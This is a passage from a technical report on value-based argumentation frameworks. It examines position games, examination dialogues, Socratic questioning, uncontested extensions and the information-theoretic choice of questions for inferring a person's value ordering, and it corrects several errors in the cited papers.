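A proponent that follows the recommended order of replies can still lose a winnable game if it doesn't backtrack. Suppose the desired argument x promotes value v, while y, z and u all promote w. Argument y attacks x, the optional argument z attacks y, and u attacks z. When the opponent plays y, the recommended reply is W1, so the proponent adds z. The opponent then plays u. The proponent is stuck, because no argument attacks u and no preference can block an attack between two arguments with the same value. It has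 to backtrack to its reply to y and use W2 instead, ranking v above w. The position is then just {x}. The order of replies can therefore only be a guide to what to try first. If the rules banned W2 whenever W1 was possible, completeness would fail.

*Explaining preferences with argument positions*, a short 2005 conference paper by Doutre, Bench-Capon and Dunne, treats the first three replies as computationally easy and attributes the difficulty to having to use the fourth. The example above shows that an easy reply can also lead to a dead end. No rule for choosing replies is likely to avoid all long searches, because the translation of 3-SAT formulas described earlier also works for positions. A position containing the target argument exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

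Bench-Capon and colleagues suggest two rules of thumb to reduce backtracking. One is to answer an attacker with an argument of the same value where possible, since that attack will succeed however the ordering develops. The other is to prefer replies that keep optional arguments available. In their abstract example, an optional argument j attacks another member of the position, g, but the proponent also needs j to defeat a third argument, k. The proponent does better to rank g's value above j's, so that both stay, than to choose preferences under which the position defeats j. By the end, the proponent has kept eight desired arguments with the help of three optional ones, and the six declared preferences leave only three of the 120 possible orderings of the five values.

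One detail of the soundness theorem is wrong, because a winning set can contain an argument that no longer defends anything. Suppose y₁ and y₂ both promote w and attack the desired argument x, which promotes v. The optional argument z, which also promotes w, attacks y₁. The proponent answers y₁ by adding z, then answers y₂ by ranking v above w. This ranking also blocks the attack from y₁, so z is no longer needed to defend x, and {x, z} does not meet the definition of a position. Removing every optional argument that no longer helps to defend a desired one fixes the error and always leaves an admissible set.

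### Hal and Carla with twelve arguments

Bench-Capon and colleagues demonstrate the game on a longer version of the insulin case. This version, from Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, adds the question of who can afford to replace the insulin. If Hal has money, he can compensate Carla. If he has none but she has some, she can buy more herself, because her need is less urgent. If neither has money, taking the insulin endangers her life.

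The values are Hal's life, Carla's life, Hal's wealth and Carla's wealth, together with truth, which every audience ranks first. The arguments are:

- **A1** (Hal's life): Hal should take the insulin.
- **A2** (Carla's life): Hal should not take it.
- **A3** (Carla's life): Hal should compensate Carla.
- **A4** (truth): Carla has money.
- **A5** (Hal's wealth): Carla should buy more insulin.
- **A6** (truth): Carla has no money.
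- **A7** (Carla's wealth): Carla should not buy insulin.
- **A8** (truth): Hal has money.
- **A9** (truth): Hal has no money.
- **A10** (Carla's wealth): Even if Carla has money, Hal should not take her insulin.
- **A11** (Hal's wealth): Even if Hal has money, he should not compensate Carla.
- **A12** (Carla's life): Carla should buy more insulin.

Bench-Capon and colleagues consider five value orderings, all of which rank each person's life above that person's own wealth. The same ordering describes a different character depending on who holds it.

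| Ordering, from highest to lowest | If Hal holds it | If Carla holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Both lives, then both people's wealth | Impartial | Impartial |
| Hal's life, Carla's life, Hal's wealth, Carla's wealth | Self-interested | Noble |
| Hal's life, Hal's wealth, Carla's life, Carla's wealth | Selfish | Sacrificial |
| Carla's life, Hal's life, Carla's wealth, Hal's wealth | Noble | Self-interested |
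| Carla's life, Carla's wealth, Hal's life, Hal's wealth | Sacrificial | Selfish |

(In the 2007 paper, the third ordering has its last two values the other way round, which looks like a misprint. The four results are the same either way.)

None of the four dialogues needs the first stage, because no desired argument attacks another. The second stage runs as follows:

| Dialogue | Desired arguments | Opponent plays | Proponent replies |
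|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla agree | A1, A3, A4, A8 | A10 | Hal's life above Carla's wealth (W2) |
| | | A11 | Carla's life above Hal's wealth (W2) |
| Hal keeps his money | A1, A4, A5, A8, A11 | A7 | Hal's wealth above Carla's wealth (W2) |
| | | A10 | Hal's life above Carla's wealth (W2) |
| Coleman | A2, A9 | A5 | Carla's life above Hal's wealth (W2) |
| | | A4 | Adds A6 (W1) |
| Christie | A1, A9 | A10 | Hal's life above Carla's wealth (W2) |
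| | | A2 | Adds A12 (W1) |
| | | A6 | Adds A4 (W1) |

In the first dialogue, Hal and Carla look for a position they can share. Hal wants to live, Carla wants compensation, and each admits to having money. The opponent cannot use A2, the threat to Carla's life, because A4 is already in the position and defeats it. That leaves A10 and A11, the two arguments about wealth. No argument attacks either of them, so the proponent can answer them only with preferences. The resulting ordering rules out anyone selfish or sacrificial and leaves the other three rows of the first table.

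In the second dialogue, Hal also wants to keep his money. He drops the argument for compensation and insists that Carla should buy the insulin and that he should not have to pay. To keep these arguments, he has to rank his own wealth above hers. Bench-Capon and colleagues conclude that Hal must be either selfish or self-interested.

The conclusion about a self-interested Hal is wrong, because only a selfish Hal can keep his money. The dialogue never compares Carla's life with Hal's wealth, and a self-interested Hal ranks her life higher. For him, A11's attack on A3 therefore fails, and A8 defeats the claim that he has no money. He accepts A3, so he should pay. He still accepts A11, but the test that Bench-Capon and colleagues use to decide what to do excludes it because its attack fails.

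The difference comes from how the arguments are labelled with values. In the original analysis by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, compensation by Hal and a purchase by Carla both promote Carla's life, so the choice between them depends only on whose money matters more. A self-interested Hal can then refuse to pay. The twelve-argument version allows each argument only one value, so Carla's life supports compensation and only Hal's wealth counts against it.

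### What separates Coleman from Christie

The last two dialogues represent the views of Coleman and Christie. Coleman held that Hal may take the insulin but must compensate Carla, so if Hal has no money he should not take it. Christie held that Hal may take it even then, since nobody should die because of poverty. When Hal has no money, Coleman therefore wants A2 and rejects A1, and Christie does the opposite.

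The game extracts one preference each from Coleman, who ranks Carla's life above Hal's wealth, and Christie, who ranks Hal's life above Carla's wealth. According to Bench-Capon and colleagues, the two disagree about whose interests may come first if someone has to choose, with Coleman favouring Carla and Christie favouring Hal.

The two preferences are compatible, so they do not show this. Anyone who ranks both lives above both people's wealth holds both preferences, as do the self-interested and noble characters in the table. Coleman's preference may also be unnecessary. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's analysis, the fact that Carla has no money also attacks the argument that she should buy insulin. If that attack belongs in the twelve-argument version too, the proponent should answer A5 with A6, since W1 comes before W2. A6 also defeats A4, so the opponent has no further move and Coleman wins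 without declaring any preference.

The transcripts differ on a fact. Coleman's position includes A6, that Carla has no money, and Christie's includes A4, that she has some. Both dialogues fix Hal's finances but leave Carla's optional, so each proponent can assume whichever fact helps. Ranking truth highest does not prevent this, because A4 and A6 attack each other and have the same value. They form a single-value cycle, as do A8 and A9, and the usual condition on VAFs excludes such cycles. The questioner needs to settle these facts before the game begins, as the first two dialogues do by making them desired arguments.

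Suppose instead that both theorists accept that neither Hal nor Carla has money. Hal cannot compensate Carla and she cannot buy more, so neither answer to A2 is available. Christie can then keep A1 only by ranking Hal's life above both Carla's life and her wealth. Atkinson and Bench-Capon find the same condition for this situation. If Coleman has a complete ranking that puts both lives above both people's wealth, he can exclude A1 only by ranking Carla's life above Hal's. The two theorists then genuinely disagree about values, which fits the verdict of Bench-Capon and colleagues.

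The game would draw the preference between the two lives from Christie but not from Coleman. To keep A2, Coleman only has to defend it against attacks, none of which involve Hal's life. Including A1 among his rejected arguments makes no difference, because the opponent never makes him show that his ordering leads to its rejection.

Hal's own choice is harder to interpret, because he does not know whether Carla has money. If he believes she has some, taking the insulin shows only that he ranks his life above her wealth. Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue that to justify taking it in both situations, he has to rank his life above hers. They regard this as excusable though not morally correct, since the only ordering that would forbid it in both situations ranks Carla's wealth above Hal's life. To infer Hal's ordering from his action, a questioner therefore needs to know what he believed at the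 time.

### How the rules of play affect the ordering

A framework of three arguments is enough to show how much the result can depend on the order of the replies. Argument p is for raising income tax for the sake of equality. Argument q, that the rise would discourage enterprise, attacks p. Argument r, that keeping taxes low for business would mean closing hospitals, attacks q and promotes health. The party wants to keep p, and r is optional.

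When the opponent plays q, the proponent first considers W1, which fails because r promotes a different value from q and R does not yet rank health above enterprise. The proponent then uses W2 and ranks equality above enterprise, after which the opponent has no move. The game ends with the position {p} and one recorded preference. W3 would also have worked, by ranking health above enterprise so that r defeats q, but the proponent never reaches it.

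Three values have six complete orderings, and the four that don't put enterprise first lead to the acceptance of p. Three of these four rank equality above enterprise, as the game records. The fourth ranks health first, enterprise second and equality last. Someone with this ordering supports the tax rise because of the hospitals, but the game wrongly records that they prefer equality to enterprise. If the proponent tried W3 before W2, the game would instead record health above enterprise, which would be wrong for someone who ranks equality first, enterprise second and health last.

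The party's support for p shows only that it does not rank enterprise first, so it ranks equality or health, or both, above enterprise. R cannot record this "or" because it is a list of definite preferences.

The outcome also depends on how the party sorts the arguments. If the party lists r as desired along with p, the opponent cannot play q, because r defeats it as long as health and enterprise are unranked. The proponent wins immediately, and the game records no preferences. Yet the party would lose p if it later ranked enterprise first, since r's attack on q would then fail and q's attack on p would succeed. A win therefore guarantees that the recorded preferences support the position as they stand, but not that every complete ordering compatible with them will.

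The four-argument insulin case gives a more serious result, because the proponent can reach opposite orderings. Suppose Hal wants to keep B, which lets him take the insulin, and rejects C, the claim that it is Carla's property. D, the promise to replace it, is optional. The opponent plays C. D attacks C and has the same value as C, but B attacks D, so the proponent cannot add D under W1. It uses W2 and ranks life above property. It could instead have used W4 to add D and rank property above life.

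W2 gives the wrong answer if Hal's rejection of C is a real verdict, because only an audience that ranks property above life accepts B and rejects C. In that case the game produces an ordering that contradicts what Hal said when he sorted the arguments, although every move follows the rules and the position {B} is sound. A questioner who wants to infer Hal's ordering should check the full set of arguments accepted under the ordering the game produces, and backtrack if the set includes any that he rejected.

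Some recorded preferences depend less on the rules. Preferences from the first stage are necessary because an argument and its attacker can't both be accepted without them. A preference from the second stage is also necessary if nothing attacks the argument it answers, as with A7, A10 and A11 in the longer insulin case. Anyone who accepts both A1 and A3 must rank Hal's life above Carla's wealth and Carla's life above Hal's wealth, whatever order the proponent's replies come in. So the first dialogue between Hal and Carla is good evidence about their values if the framework is right and they sorted the arguments honestly.

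For the other preferences, Bench-Capon and colleagues can reply, following Searle, that there may be no earlier ranking for the game to get wrong. Doutre and colleagues make the weaker claim that we cannot assume people consciously understand their preferences before they reason about a particular situation. If people have a ranking without being aware of it, the game can still misreport it. The voter who cares most about hospitals may never have ranked health, enterprise and equality, but may have made years of choices that fit one ranking and not another.

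Even if there is no earlier ranking, Searle's claim does not explain why the party should rank equality above enterprise rather than health above enterprise, since either ranking would defend the tax rise. The proponent chooses the former to avoid having to defend another argument, a reason that may not matter to the party. Yet the choice binds the party for the rest of the dispute. If the ranking is to be the party's own commitment, the party has to choose between the two replies itself, knowing that either would be enough.

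## Questioning a party that may evade or mislead

The position game works for a party that sorts its arguments honestly and wants help defending them, but a politician in an interview or a witness under cross-examination may prefer to hide their value ordering. In 2005, Dunne, Doutre and Bench-Capon proposed a game for such exchanges, which they call examination dialogues, in *Discovering Inconsistency through Examination Dialogues*. In an examination dialogue, a questioner asks a responder for opinions to learn the responder's position or expose an inconsistency in it. The paper adds this type to the dialogue types that the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe listed in 1995.

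An examiner at a university viva already has beliefs about the topic, whereas someone seeking information usually lacks it. Unlike a persuader, an examiner may not need the responder to end up agreeing. These roles can be combined, since an information seeker can probe for inconsistencies before relying on the answers, and a persuader can expose one before offering an alternative. *Examination dialogue* (Walton, 2006) applies the idea to the questioning of experts, especially in law.

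### The moves

Both players know the VAF, but only the responder knows the responder's ordering. The questioner moves first and has four kinds of move:

- **Ask:** Ask about an argument that has not come up before. The responder accepts it, denies it or declines to comment.
- **Found:** Claim to know the responder's view of an argument on which the responder declined to comment.
- **Resolve:** Name a set of arguments that the responder has accepted or denied, and claim that at least one of those replies must be wrong.
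- **Concede:** Admit to having found neither a hidden view nor an inconsistency.

The last three moves end the game. The questioner wins by making a "found" or "resolve" claim, which it may do only if it can justify the claim. If the questioner concedes, the responder wins. A game on a framework of n arguments lasts at most 2n + 1 moves, because the questioner cannot repeat a question.

These rules reward the questioner for exposing evasion or inconsistency, not for learning the responder's value ordering. A responder who has a complete ranking and answers every question truthfully always wins, because the questioner has no silence to fill in and no inconsistency to find. Yet the questioner then knows every argument the responder accepts, which is enough for the top-down procedure to list the orderings that could explain them.

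### A cycle of three arguments

Dunne and colleagues illustrate the game with three arguments. Argument x attacks y, y attacks z, and z attacks x. Arguments x and z promote value A, and y promotes value B.

The four-argument insulin case contains this cycle, with property as A and life as B. Argument x is that the insulin belongs to Carla, y is that Hal may take it because he will die without it, and z is that he can replace it later. The fourth argument attacks nothing, so we can leave it out.

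The preferred extensions are therefore the same as before. A responder who ranks A above B accepts {y, z}, because y's attack on z fails. One who ranks B above A accepts {x, y}, because x's attack on y fails.

Both orderings lead to y. If the responder denies y, the questioner wins with a "resolve" claim about that single reply. If the responder declines to comment on y, the questioner wins by claiming to have found that the responder accepts it. Once the responder has accepted y, the result depends on the replies about x and z:

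| | Accepts z | Denies z | No comment on z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepts x** | Questioner wins: inconsistent | Responder wins | Questioner wins: must deny z |
| **Denies x** | Responder wins | Questioner wins: inconsistent | Questioner wins: must accept z |
| **No comment on x** | Questioner wins: must deny x | Questioner wins: must accept x | Responder wins |

The responder can hide the ordering by declining to comment on both x and z, but not by declining on only one of them. Declining every question also fails, because it gives away y, and so does reversing every true answer, because the responder then has to deny y.

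A more selective lie can mislead the questioner. Suppose the responder ranks property above life and so accepts y and z. The responder can tell the truth about y but accept x and deny z. An honest person who ranks life above property would give the same replies, so the questioner has to concede and will infer the reverse of the true ordering. Dunne and colleagues note that the questioner cannot detect this kind of lie.

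An honest responder can also lose the game. Someone who has never compared life with property has no preference that would block any of the three attacks. The only preferred extension is then empty, so this person would deny y along with x and z. The questioner would win with a "resolve" claim, even though the responder is undecided and answered accurately. If Searle is right that people typically form preferences while deliberating, such responders may be common, and a questioner should check whether they have a ranking before calling them inconsistent.

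### Turning the replies into a formula

In larger frameworks, the questioner needs a systematic way to find inconsistencies and hidden views. Dunne and colleagues translate the framework into a formula of propositional logic. The variable in(p) is true if the responder accepts argument p, and above(v, w) is true if the responder ranks value v above value w. The formula is true when the ordering is transitive and ranks no value above itself, and the accepted arguments form an admissible set under that ordering.

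The clause for each attack from p to q requires that in(p) is false, in(q) is false, or above(η(q), η(p)) is true, so a responder can accept both arguments only by ranking q's value above p's. Other clauses require the accepted arguments to defend each other. Transitivity needs a clause for each choice of three values, such as "if above(u, v) and above(v, w), then above(u, w)". With extra variables to keep the clauses short, the whole formula has O(|A| + k³) clauses, where |A| is the number of attacks and k is the number of values.

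After each reply, the questioner sets the corresponding variable to match. If no assignment of true and false to the remaining variables satisfies the formula, the replies are inconsistent. If the responder declined to comment on p, the questioner can test the formula with in(p) true and then with in(p) false. If only one version has a solution, the questioner can infer the responder's view on p.

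The published conditions are too weak for this purpose because admissibility does not require a responder to accept everything the ordering supports. In the three-argument cycle, a responder who denies y should lose, but the formula has a solution in which the responder accepts nothing, since the empty set is always admissible. It also has a solution in which the responder accepts y and denies both x and z, because {y} is admissible for anyone who ranks B above A.

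Two further conditions solve the problem. The ordering must rank every pair of values, and every argument that the responder does not accept must be defeated by one that the responder accepts. These conditions identify the preferred extension of a specific audience and add few clauses to the formula. For the cycle, the formula then has only two solutions, one with A above B and {y, z} accepted, and the other with B above A and {x, y} accepted. All the results in the table follow.

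### When silence is safe

A responder who wants to hide a view has to work out whether silence would reveal it. Silence on p is safe if two complete orderings fit the responder's other replies, one that leads to accepting p and one that leads to rejecting it. Two such orderings are quick to check once supplied, but they may be slow to find. Dunne and colleagues state that deciding whether silence on p loses is coNP-complete.

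The earlier proof for objective acceptability also applies here. It adds an argument that every specific audience accepts exactly when a formula is unsatisfiable, and in that case a responder who stays silent about the argument loses. If the argument has a value of its own, any audience that ranks that value first accepts it. When the formula is satisfiable, some audiences therefore accept the argument and others don't, so the responder can safely stay silent. The questioner faces the same difficulty, because to win they must prove that the responder could hold only one view.

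In the formal game, a party can stay silent without penalty unless the questioner can infer the hidden view. Evasion is riskier in real interviews. Clayman (2001) writes in *Answers and Evasions* that people treat answering a question as a basic moral obligation, and that interviewers respond to evasion with follow-up questions and rebukes. When Robert Rubin, Treasury secretary under President Clinton, avoided a difficult question about gasoline taxes by giving a rosy account of the economy, he was reprimanded. The questioner in the formal game cannot press the point like this, because each argument can come up only once.

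### Asking how an argument is defended

A responder reveals nothing about the ordering by accepting y. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2008), in *Asking the Right Question*, therefore have the questioner ask for the responder's reasons. They want a question that the responder cannot evade and can answer only by committing to an underlying principle.

In the insulin case, the questioner can ask someone who thinks Hal may take the insulin how they would answer the objection that it belongs to Carla. There are two possible defences:

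- "He can replace it later." This relies on z, which y attacks. The responder already accepts y and can accept both only by ranking property above life.
- "His life matters more than her property." This means that x's attack on y fails, so the responder ranks life above property.

The example in *Asking the Right Question* is a framework of seven arguments that contains the same cycle, and the corresponding question leads to the same choice.

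The responder can still refuse to explain, and the questioner then cannot infer the reason, because both defences are possible. So the questioner relies on a rule of conduct to force the commitment, namely that people must defend their claims when challenged. An examiner can enforce this rule by failing the candidate, and an interviewer can rebuke a politician, but someone questioning a stranger may have no such power.

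### Which arguments to challenge

To find arguments worth challenging, Bench-Capon and colleagues use a concept that Dunne (2007), in *Uncontested Semantics for Value-Based Argumentation*, analyses in detail. A set S of arguments is an *uncontested extension* for an ordering R if it meets two conditions:

1. S is admissible when every attack succeeds, as in a framework without values.
2. Every specific audience compatible with R accepts every argument in S.

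The second condition is necessary because a set can defend itself when values are ignored and still contain arguments that some audiences reject. Suppose a attacks b and b attacks c, where a and c promote value A and b promotes value B. If values are ignored, a defeats b and so defends c. But for an audience that ranks B above A, a's attack fails and b defeats c.

Each VAF has exactly one largest uncontested extension for a given ordering, because the union of any two uncontested extensions is also uncontested. Dunne's proof shows that no argument in one extension can attack an argument in the other. Suppose p₁ in the first extension attacks q₁ in the second. Every compatible audience accepts both, so q₁'s value must rank above p₁'s. The second extension must defend q₁, so it contains some q₂ that attacks p₁, and p₁'s value must rank above q₂'s. The first extension must then contain an argument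 that attacks q₂, and so on. Each step requires a lower-ranked value, but there are only finitely many values, so p₁ cannot attack q₁.

The questioner challenges the arguments that every compatible audience accepts but that lie outside the largest uncontested extension. In the insulin case, the only argument that every specific audience accepts is that Hal may take the insulin. This argument does not attack the claim about Carla's property, so it cannot defend itself without values. The largest uncontested extension is therefore empty, so the questioner challenges this argument.

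Suppose instead that four arguments form a ring in which a attacks b, b attacks c, c attacks d and d attacks a. Let a and b promote one value and c and d the other. Both orderings of the values lead to {a, c}. A responder who has to defend a against d can cite c, which defeats d under either ordering because they share a value. In the same way, a defends c against b. Since {a, c} is uncontested, the questioner learns nothing by challenging either argument.

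If the responder hasn't declared any preferences, a full defence of an argument that this test selects always rules out at least one ordering. For each attacker, the responder must either say that the attack fails, which requires a preference, or cite a defender. If some specific audiences reject that defender, accepting it rules out their orderings. If every specific audience accepted all the defenders, those defenders and the challenged argument would form an uncontested extension, and the test would not have selected that argument. The questioner may have to keep asking how each defender is defended before getting an informative answer.

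The test can miss useful questions, as one of Dunne's own examples shows. There are five arguments and three values. Argument q attacks p, r and s both attack q, and t attacks s. Arguments p and t promote A, q and s promote C, and r promotes B. Every specific audience accepts p, and {p, r, t} is an uncontested extension. Yet someone who has to defend p against q must give one of three informative answers:

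- The attack fails, so A ranks above C.
- Argument r defeats q, so B ranks above C.
- Argument s defeats q. The responder can accept s despite t's attack only by ranking C above A.

The test misses p because its first condition counts r's attack on q as a defence even for people who rank C above B, for whom that attack fails.

The opposite problem arises once the responder has declared a preference. If the responder ranks life above property in the insulin case, the questioner has nothing more to learn about the ordering. But the test still selects Hal's argument, because the first condition counts the property claim's attack on it as successful. Before applying the test again, the questioner should delete the attacks that the declared preferences block.

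Dunne shows that checking whether a set is an uncontested extension is coNP-complete, even if the attacks form a tree and no value has more than three arguments. For the largest uncontested extension, deciding whether it contains a given argument is coNP-hard, deciding whether it is empty is NP-hard, and deciding whether it equals a given set is Dᵖ-hard. Dunne also proves an upper bound: a polynomial-time algorithm can construct this extension using one batch of queries to an NP solver to check, for each argument, whether every compatible audience accepts it.

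In a small dispute, a questioner does not need such a solver. Before the responder has declared any preferences, the questioner can compute the preferred extension for every complete ordering and keep the arguments common to all of them. It then repeatedly removes any argument that has at least one attacker not attacked by a remaining argument. The arguments left form the largest uncontested extension.

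### Socratic questioning

The computer scientist Martin Caminada also models how a questioner can force commitments, but without using values. In *On the formalization Socratic dialogue*, the questioner takes the responder's claim and draws out its consequences. This follows the *elenchus*, the method of cross-examination that Plato attributes to Socrates.

In Caminada's main example, a responder claims that there will be durable tax relief next year. The questioner asks whether tax relief would cause a budget deficit, and the responder agrees that it would. The questioner then points out that a deficit leads to a fine from Brussels, which the responder also concedes. The fine would leave no money for durable tax relief, so the responder has contradicted the original claim.

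Caminada calls each of these questions a "but-then" move. The questioner reasons forwards from the responder's claim to its consequences, whereas someone answering "why?" reasons backwards to the claim's support. The questioner does not have to believe the consequences, and is committed only to the claim that the responder is committed to them. For example, an interviewer can show that a politician's plan implies higher insurance fees without believing that the fees will rise.

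The responder can escape by challenging one of the rules. In another version of the example, the responder doubts that a deficit will lead to a fine, because France and Germany also have deficits and the European Union is unlikely to enforce a rule against their interests. The responder then bears the burden of proof, which Caminada considers reasonable when both sides already accept the rule in general, as two lawyers accept the general principles of their jurisdiction.

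A question about values can take the same form: "You accept that Hal may take the insulin and that he can replace it later. But then you rank property above life." This inference always holds given the VAF, but people may reasonably reject part of the VAF. For example, they may see replacing the insulin as fair treatment of Carla whichever value ranks higher. The examination game has no move for this objection, so a questioner would have to treat such a person as either committed to the ordering or inconsistent. Caminada's model does let the responder object, but it is only a partial model. *A formal account of Socratic-style argumentation* (Caminada, 2006) leaves a complete dialogue system for Socratic reasoning to future research.

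*Preferred Semantics as Socratic Discussion* (Caminada, Dvořák and Vesic, 2016) applied the idea to Dung's frameworks. The responder claims to have a reasonable position that includes a particular argument. The questioner names an attacker of any argument the responder has accepted, and the responder must reply with an argument that attacks that attacker. The questioner cannot repeat a challenge, but the responder can repeat an answer. The responder loses if they have no reply or must both accept and reject the same argument, and wins if the questioner runs out of challenges. The paper shows that the responder can win exactly when the argument belongs to at least one preferred extension.

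This game helps explain why asking how y is defended is informative. Suppose the responder accepts y in the three-argument cycle. The questioner names x, and the only available reply is z. The questioner then names y, which attacks z, and the responder has to reject the argument that started the discussion. Without values, the responder cannot avoid this. With values, the responder can say either that x's attack on y fails, which ranks B above A, or that y's attack on z fails, which ranks A above B.

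An inconsistency is less informative about the ordering than a successful defence. *Socratic philosophizing* (2012) discusses what scholars call the problem of the elenchus, which is how Socrates can claim to have refuted a particular thesis. A contradiction among several statements shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. Similarly, a responder who accepts both x and z has made a mistake or told a lie, but the questioner cannot tell which reply to reject. The responder ranks A above B if the reply about x is false, and B above A if the reply about z is false.

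### The consistent liar

No sequence of questions in these games can expose a responder who adopts a false ordering and gives every answer that follows from it. The responder chooses a complete ranking, computes the preferred extension for that ranking and accepts exactly the arguments in it. This is quick, and can be much easier than working out when it is safe to stay silent. Asking for reasons does not help, because the liar can give the defence that fits the false ordering. Someone who secretly ranks property first can still say that Hal's life matters more than Carla's property.

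Dunne and colleagues leave open how much a questioner would gain from a limit on the number of false replies. The gain depends on how many arguments the possible preferred extensions differ in. In the three-argument cycle, {y, z} and {x, y} differ in two arguments, so if the responder answers every question, a single lie always produces an inconsistency, but two well-chosen lies produce none. In a ring of four arguments with alternating values, the two extensions have no argument in common, so a liar has to misreport all four to avoid an inconsistency. If the responder can tell at most m lies, the questioner can detect any lie as long as every two possible extensions differ in more than m arguments. Adding arguments that depend on the same preference can increase this difference, but it doesn't help against a responder who can lie without limit.

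Some questioners may not mind a false answer. Venant, Asher and Dégremont, in *Credibility and its Attacks*, point out that a participant in a political debate may ask a question despite knowing the answer, in order to make the opponent commit to one. A politician who falsely claims to rank equality above enterprise has still given voters a standard for judging later decisions. But someone trying to infer the politician's actual ordering can use the commitment only together with evidence from outside the dialogue, such as voting records or spending decisions.

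These methods rest on proofs and constructed examples, not experiments with people. Dunne and colleagues mention empirical work in progress, but it concerns strategies for selecting arguments. An experiment could assign people an ordering to hide and measure how often a questioner catches them. People who lie may make mistakes more often than the theory suggests, since they have to work out what a false ordering implies while answering. Honest people may make the same mistakes, so the experiment would also need to measure how often the questioner wrongly accuses them of lying.

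## Choosing the next question

Even an honest responder may have little time or patience, so the questioner needs to learn as much as possible from each answer. The questioner can list every complete value ordering and, after each answer, cross out those that would have produced a different one. The best next question is then the one likely to shorten the list most. The calculations below are this report's own unless the text names a source.

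### How many answers an ordering needs

There are k! complete orderings of k values, and m yes-or-no questions can produce at most 2ᵐ different sets of answers. If 2ᵐ is smaller than k!, at least two orderings lead to identical answers. Whichever questions the questioner chooses, identifying some orderings therefore takes at least log₂(k!) answers, rounded up.

| Values | Complete orderings | log₂(k!) | Answers needed in the worst case | Pairs of values |
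|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2.58 | at least 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 120 | 6.91 | at least 7 | 10 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 21.79 | at least 22 | 45 |

Questions that compare two values at a time can achieve these minimums. Because orderings are transitive, the questioner doesn't need to ask about all 45 pairs of ten values. Merge insertion, a standard sorting method, needs at most 3 comparisons for three values, 7 for five and 22 for ten.

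### What a question is worth

Information theory measures the worth of a question in bits. If the ordering fully determines the answer, the expected information is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible answer. A question with two equally likely answers gives one bit, and a question whose answer is certain gives none.

Suppose the values are equality, enterprise and health, and all six orderings are equally likely. The questioner could present just two arguments, with the one from enterprise attacking the one from equality. The responder accepts the equality argument under three orderings and rejects it under the other three. Either answer rules out half the orderings, so the question gives 1 bit of information.

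The questioner could instead use the chain of three arguments from the tax dispute, where the hospitals argument *r* attacks the enterprise argument *q*, and *q* attacks *p*, the argument for raising the tax. The responder accepts *p* under the four orderings that don't put enterprise first. The expected information is

−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits.

The two questions are worth nearly the same, but a "yes" reveals more about equality and enterprise in the direct clash, where it shows that equality ranks higher. In the chain, a "yes" leaves four orderings, three of which rank equality above enterprise, so the questioner can be only 75% confident of that preference.

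Asking why the responder accepts *p* narrows the list further. Three orderings remain if the responder says equality matters more than enterprise, and a different set of three remains if the responder says the hospitals argument defeats the enterprise argument. Someone who ranks enterprise last could truthfully give either reason. If such people choose between the two reasons at random, the question and its follow-up together give about 1.25 bits. Asking about each reason separately raises the total to 1.92 bits.

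A question that could settle everything at once may be a poor choice. In the city development case that Kim and colleagues describe, the six orderings of sustainability (S), economics (E) and traffic (T) lead to only three sets of accepted arguments:

| Accepted arguments | Orderings, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| b, c, e, f | S E T; E S T; E T S |
| b, d, e, f | S T E; T S E |
| a, d, e, f | T E S |

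If the responder accepts *a*, the questioner learns the complete ordering, but only one of the six possible orderings leads to that answer. If the responder rejects *a*, the other five remain, so the question gives 0.65 bits on average. Asking about *c* gives 1 bit, because three orderings lead to acceptance and three to rejection. If the responder rejects *c*, the questioner can then ask about *a*.

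### What no question can reveal

If the responder accepts *c*, however, more verdicts can't distinguish the three remaining orderings, because all three lead to the same accepted arguments. Even a complete set of verdicts gives only 1.46 of the 2.58 bits needed to identify the ordering.

The questioner can learn more by asking which attacks succeed. Each of the six orderings in the city case blocks a different combination of attacks, so a responder who could report which attacks are blocked would reveal the full ordering. But some of these questions are rather artificial. To tell E S T from E T S, the questioner must ask whether *a* would defeat *e*, although the responder rejects *a* under both orderings. People may find it hard to judge how strong an objection is when they have already dismissed it.

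Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, prove that the successful attacks identify the ordering of every specific audience exactly when each pair of values has an attack between an argument for one and an argument for the other. The tax chain doesn't meet this condition, because no attack connects equality with health. If enterprise ranks last, the same attacks succeed whether equality or health ranks first, so no question about this framework can show which does. Transitivity determines the order of equality and health only when enterprise ranks between them.

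For ten values, the framework therefore needs attacks across all 45 pairs, even though the questioner may need only 22 answers. A framework that represents one real dispute is unlikely to have so many. The missing comparisons don't affect which arguments the responder accepts in that dispute, but they matter if the questioner wants to apply the ordering elsewhere. To learn how the responder ranks equality against health, the questioner has to add a conflict between the two values, such as a choice between spending money on hospitals and giving it to poor families.

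Rankings of individual arguments have the same problem. *An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation* (2024) gives an example with five arguments and two preferred extensions, {A, C, E} and {A, D}. If someone accepts {A, D}, the only preference that distinguishes this choice from the alternative is D over C. Both extensions are compatible with ranking A above B and with ranking them equally, so the choice doesn't show which ranking the person holds. With three or more possible extensions, one preference may not be enough. Mahesar and colleagues point out that one preference may rule out the second extension and another the third, so both are needed to identify the first.

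### Allowing for wrong answers

Crossing out orderings is risky because a single mistaken answer can permanently remove the correct ordering. It is safer to keep them all and adjust their probabilities after each answer.

Suppose a responder is equally likely to rank equality above or below enterprise, and answers a direct question wrongly 10% of the time. An answer that favours equality is nine times as likely from someone who ranks equality higher, so the odds that this responder does so become 9 to 1, or 90% confidence. A second independent answer in favour of equality raises them to 81 to 1, or about 98.8%. If the second answer favours enterprise, the odds return to even. The starting odds also matter. If four people in five rank equality higher, a single answer that favours enterprise gives only 69% confidence that the responder ranks enterprise higher.

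Errors also reduce what each question is worth. The expected information becomes

H(answer) − E[H(answer | ordering)],

which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the questioner knew the ordering. At a 10% error rate, a direct clash gives 0.53 bits instead of 1, and the question about *p* in the chain gives 0.48 instead of 0.92. Identifying an ordering of ten values then takes about 41 answers instead of 22. A questioner who never repeats a question will often be wrong somewhere. The chance that seven answers are all correct is 48%, and for 22 answers it is 10%.

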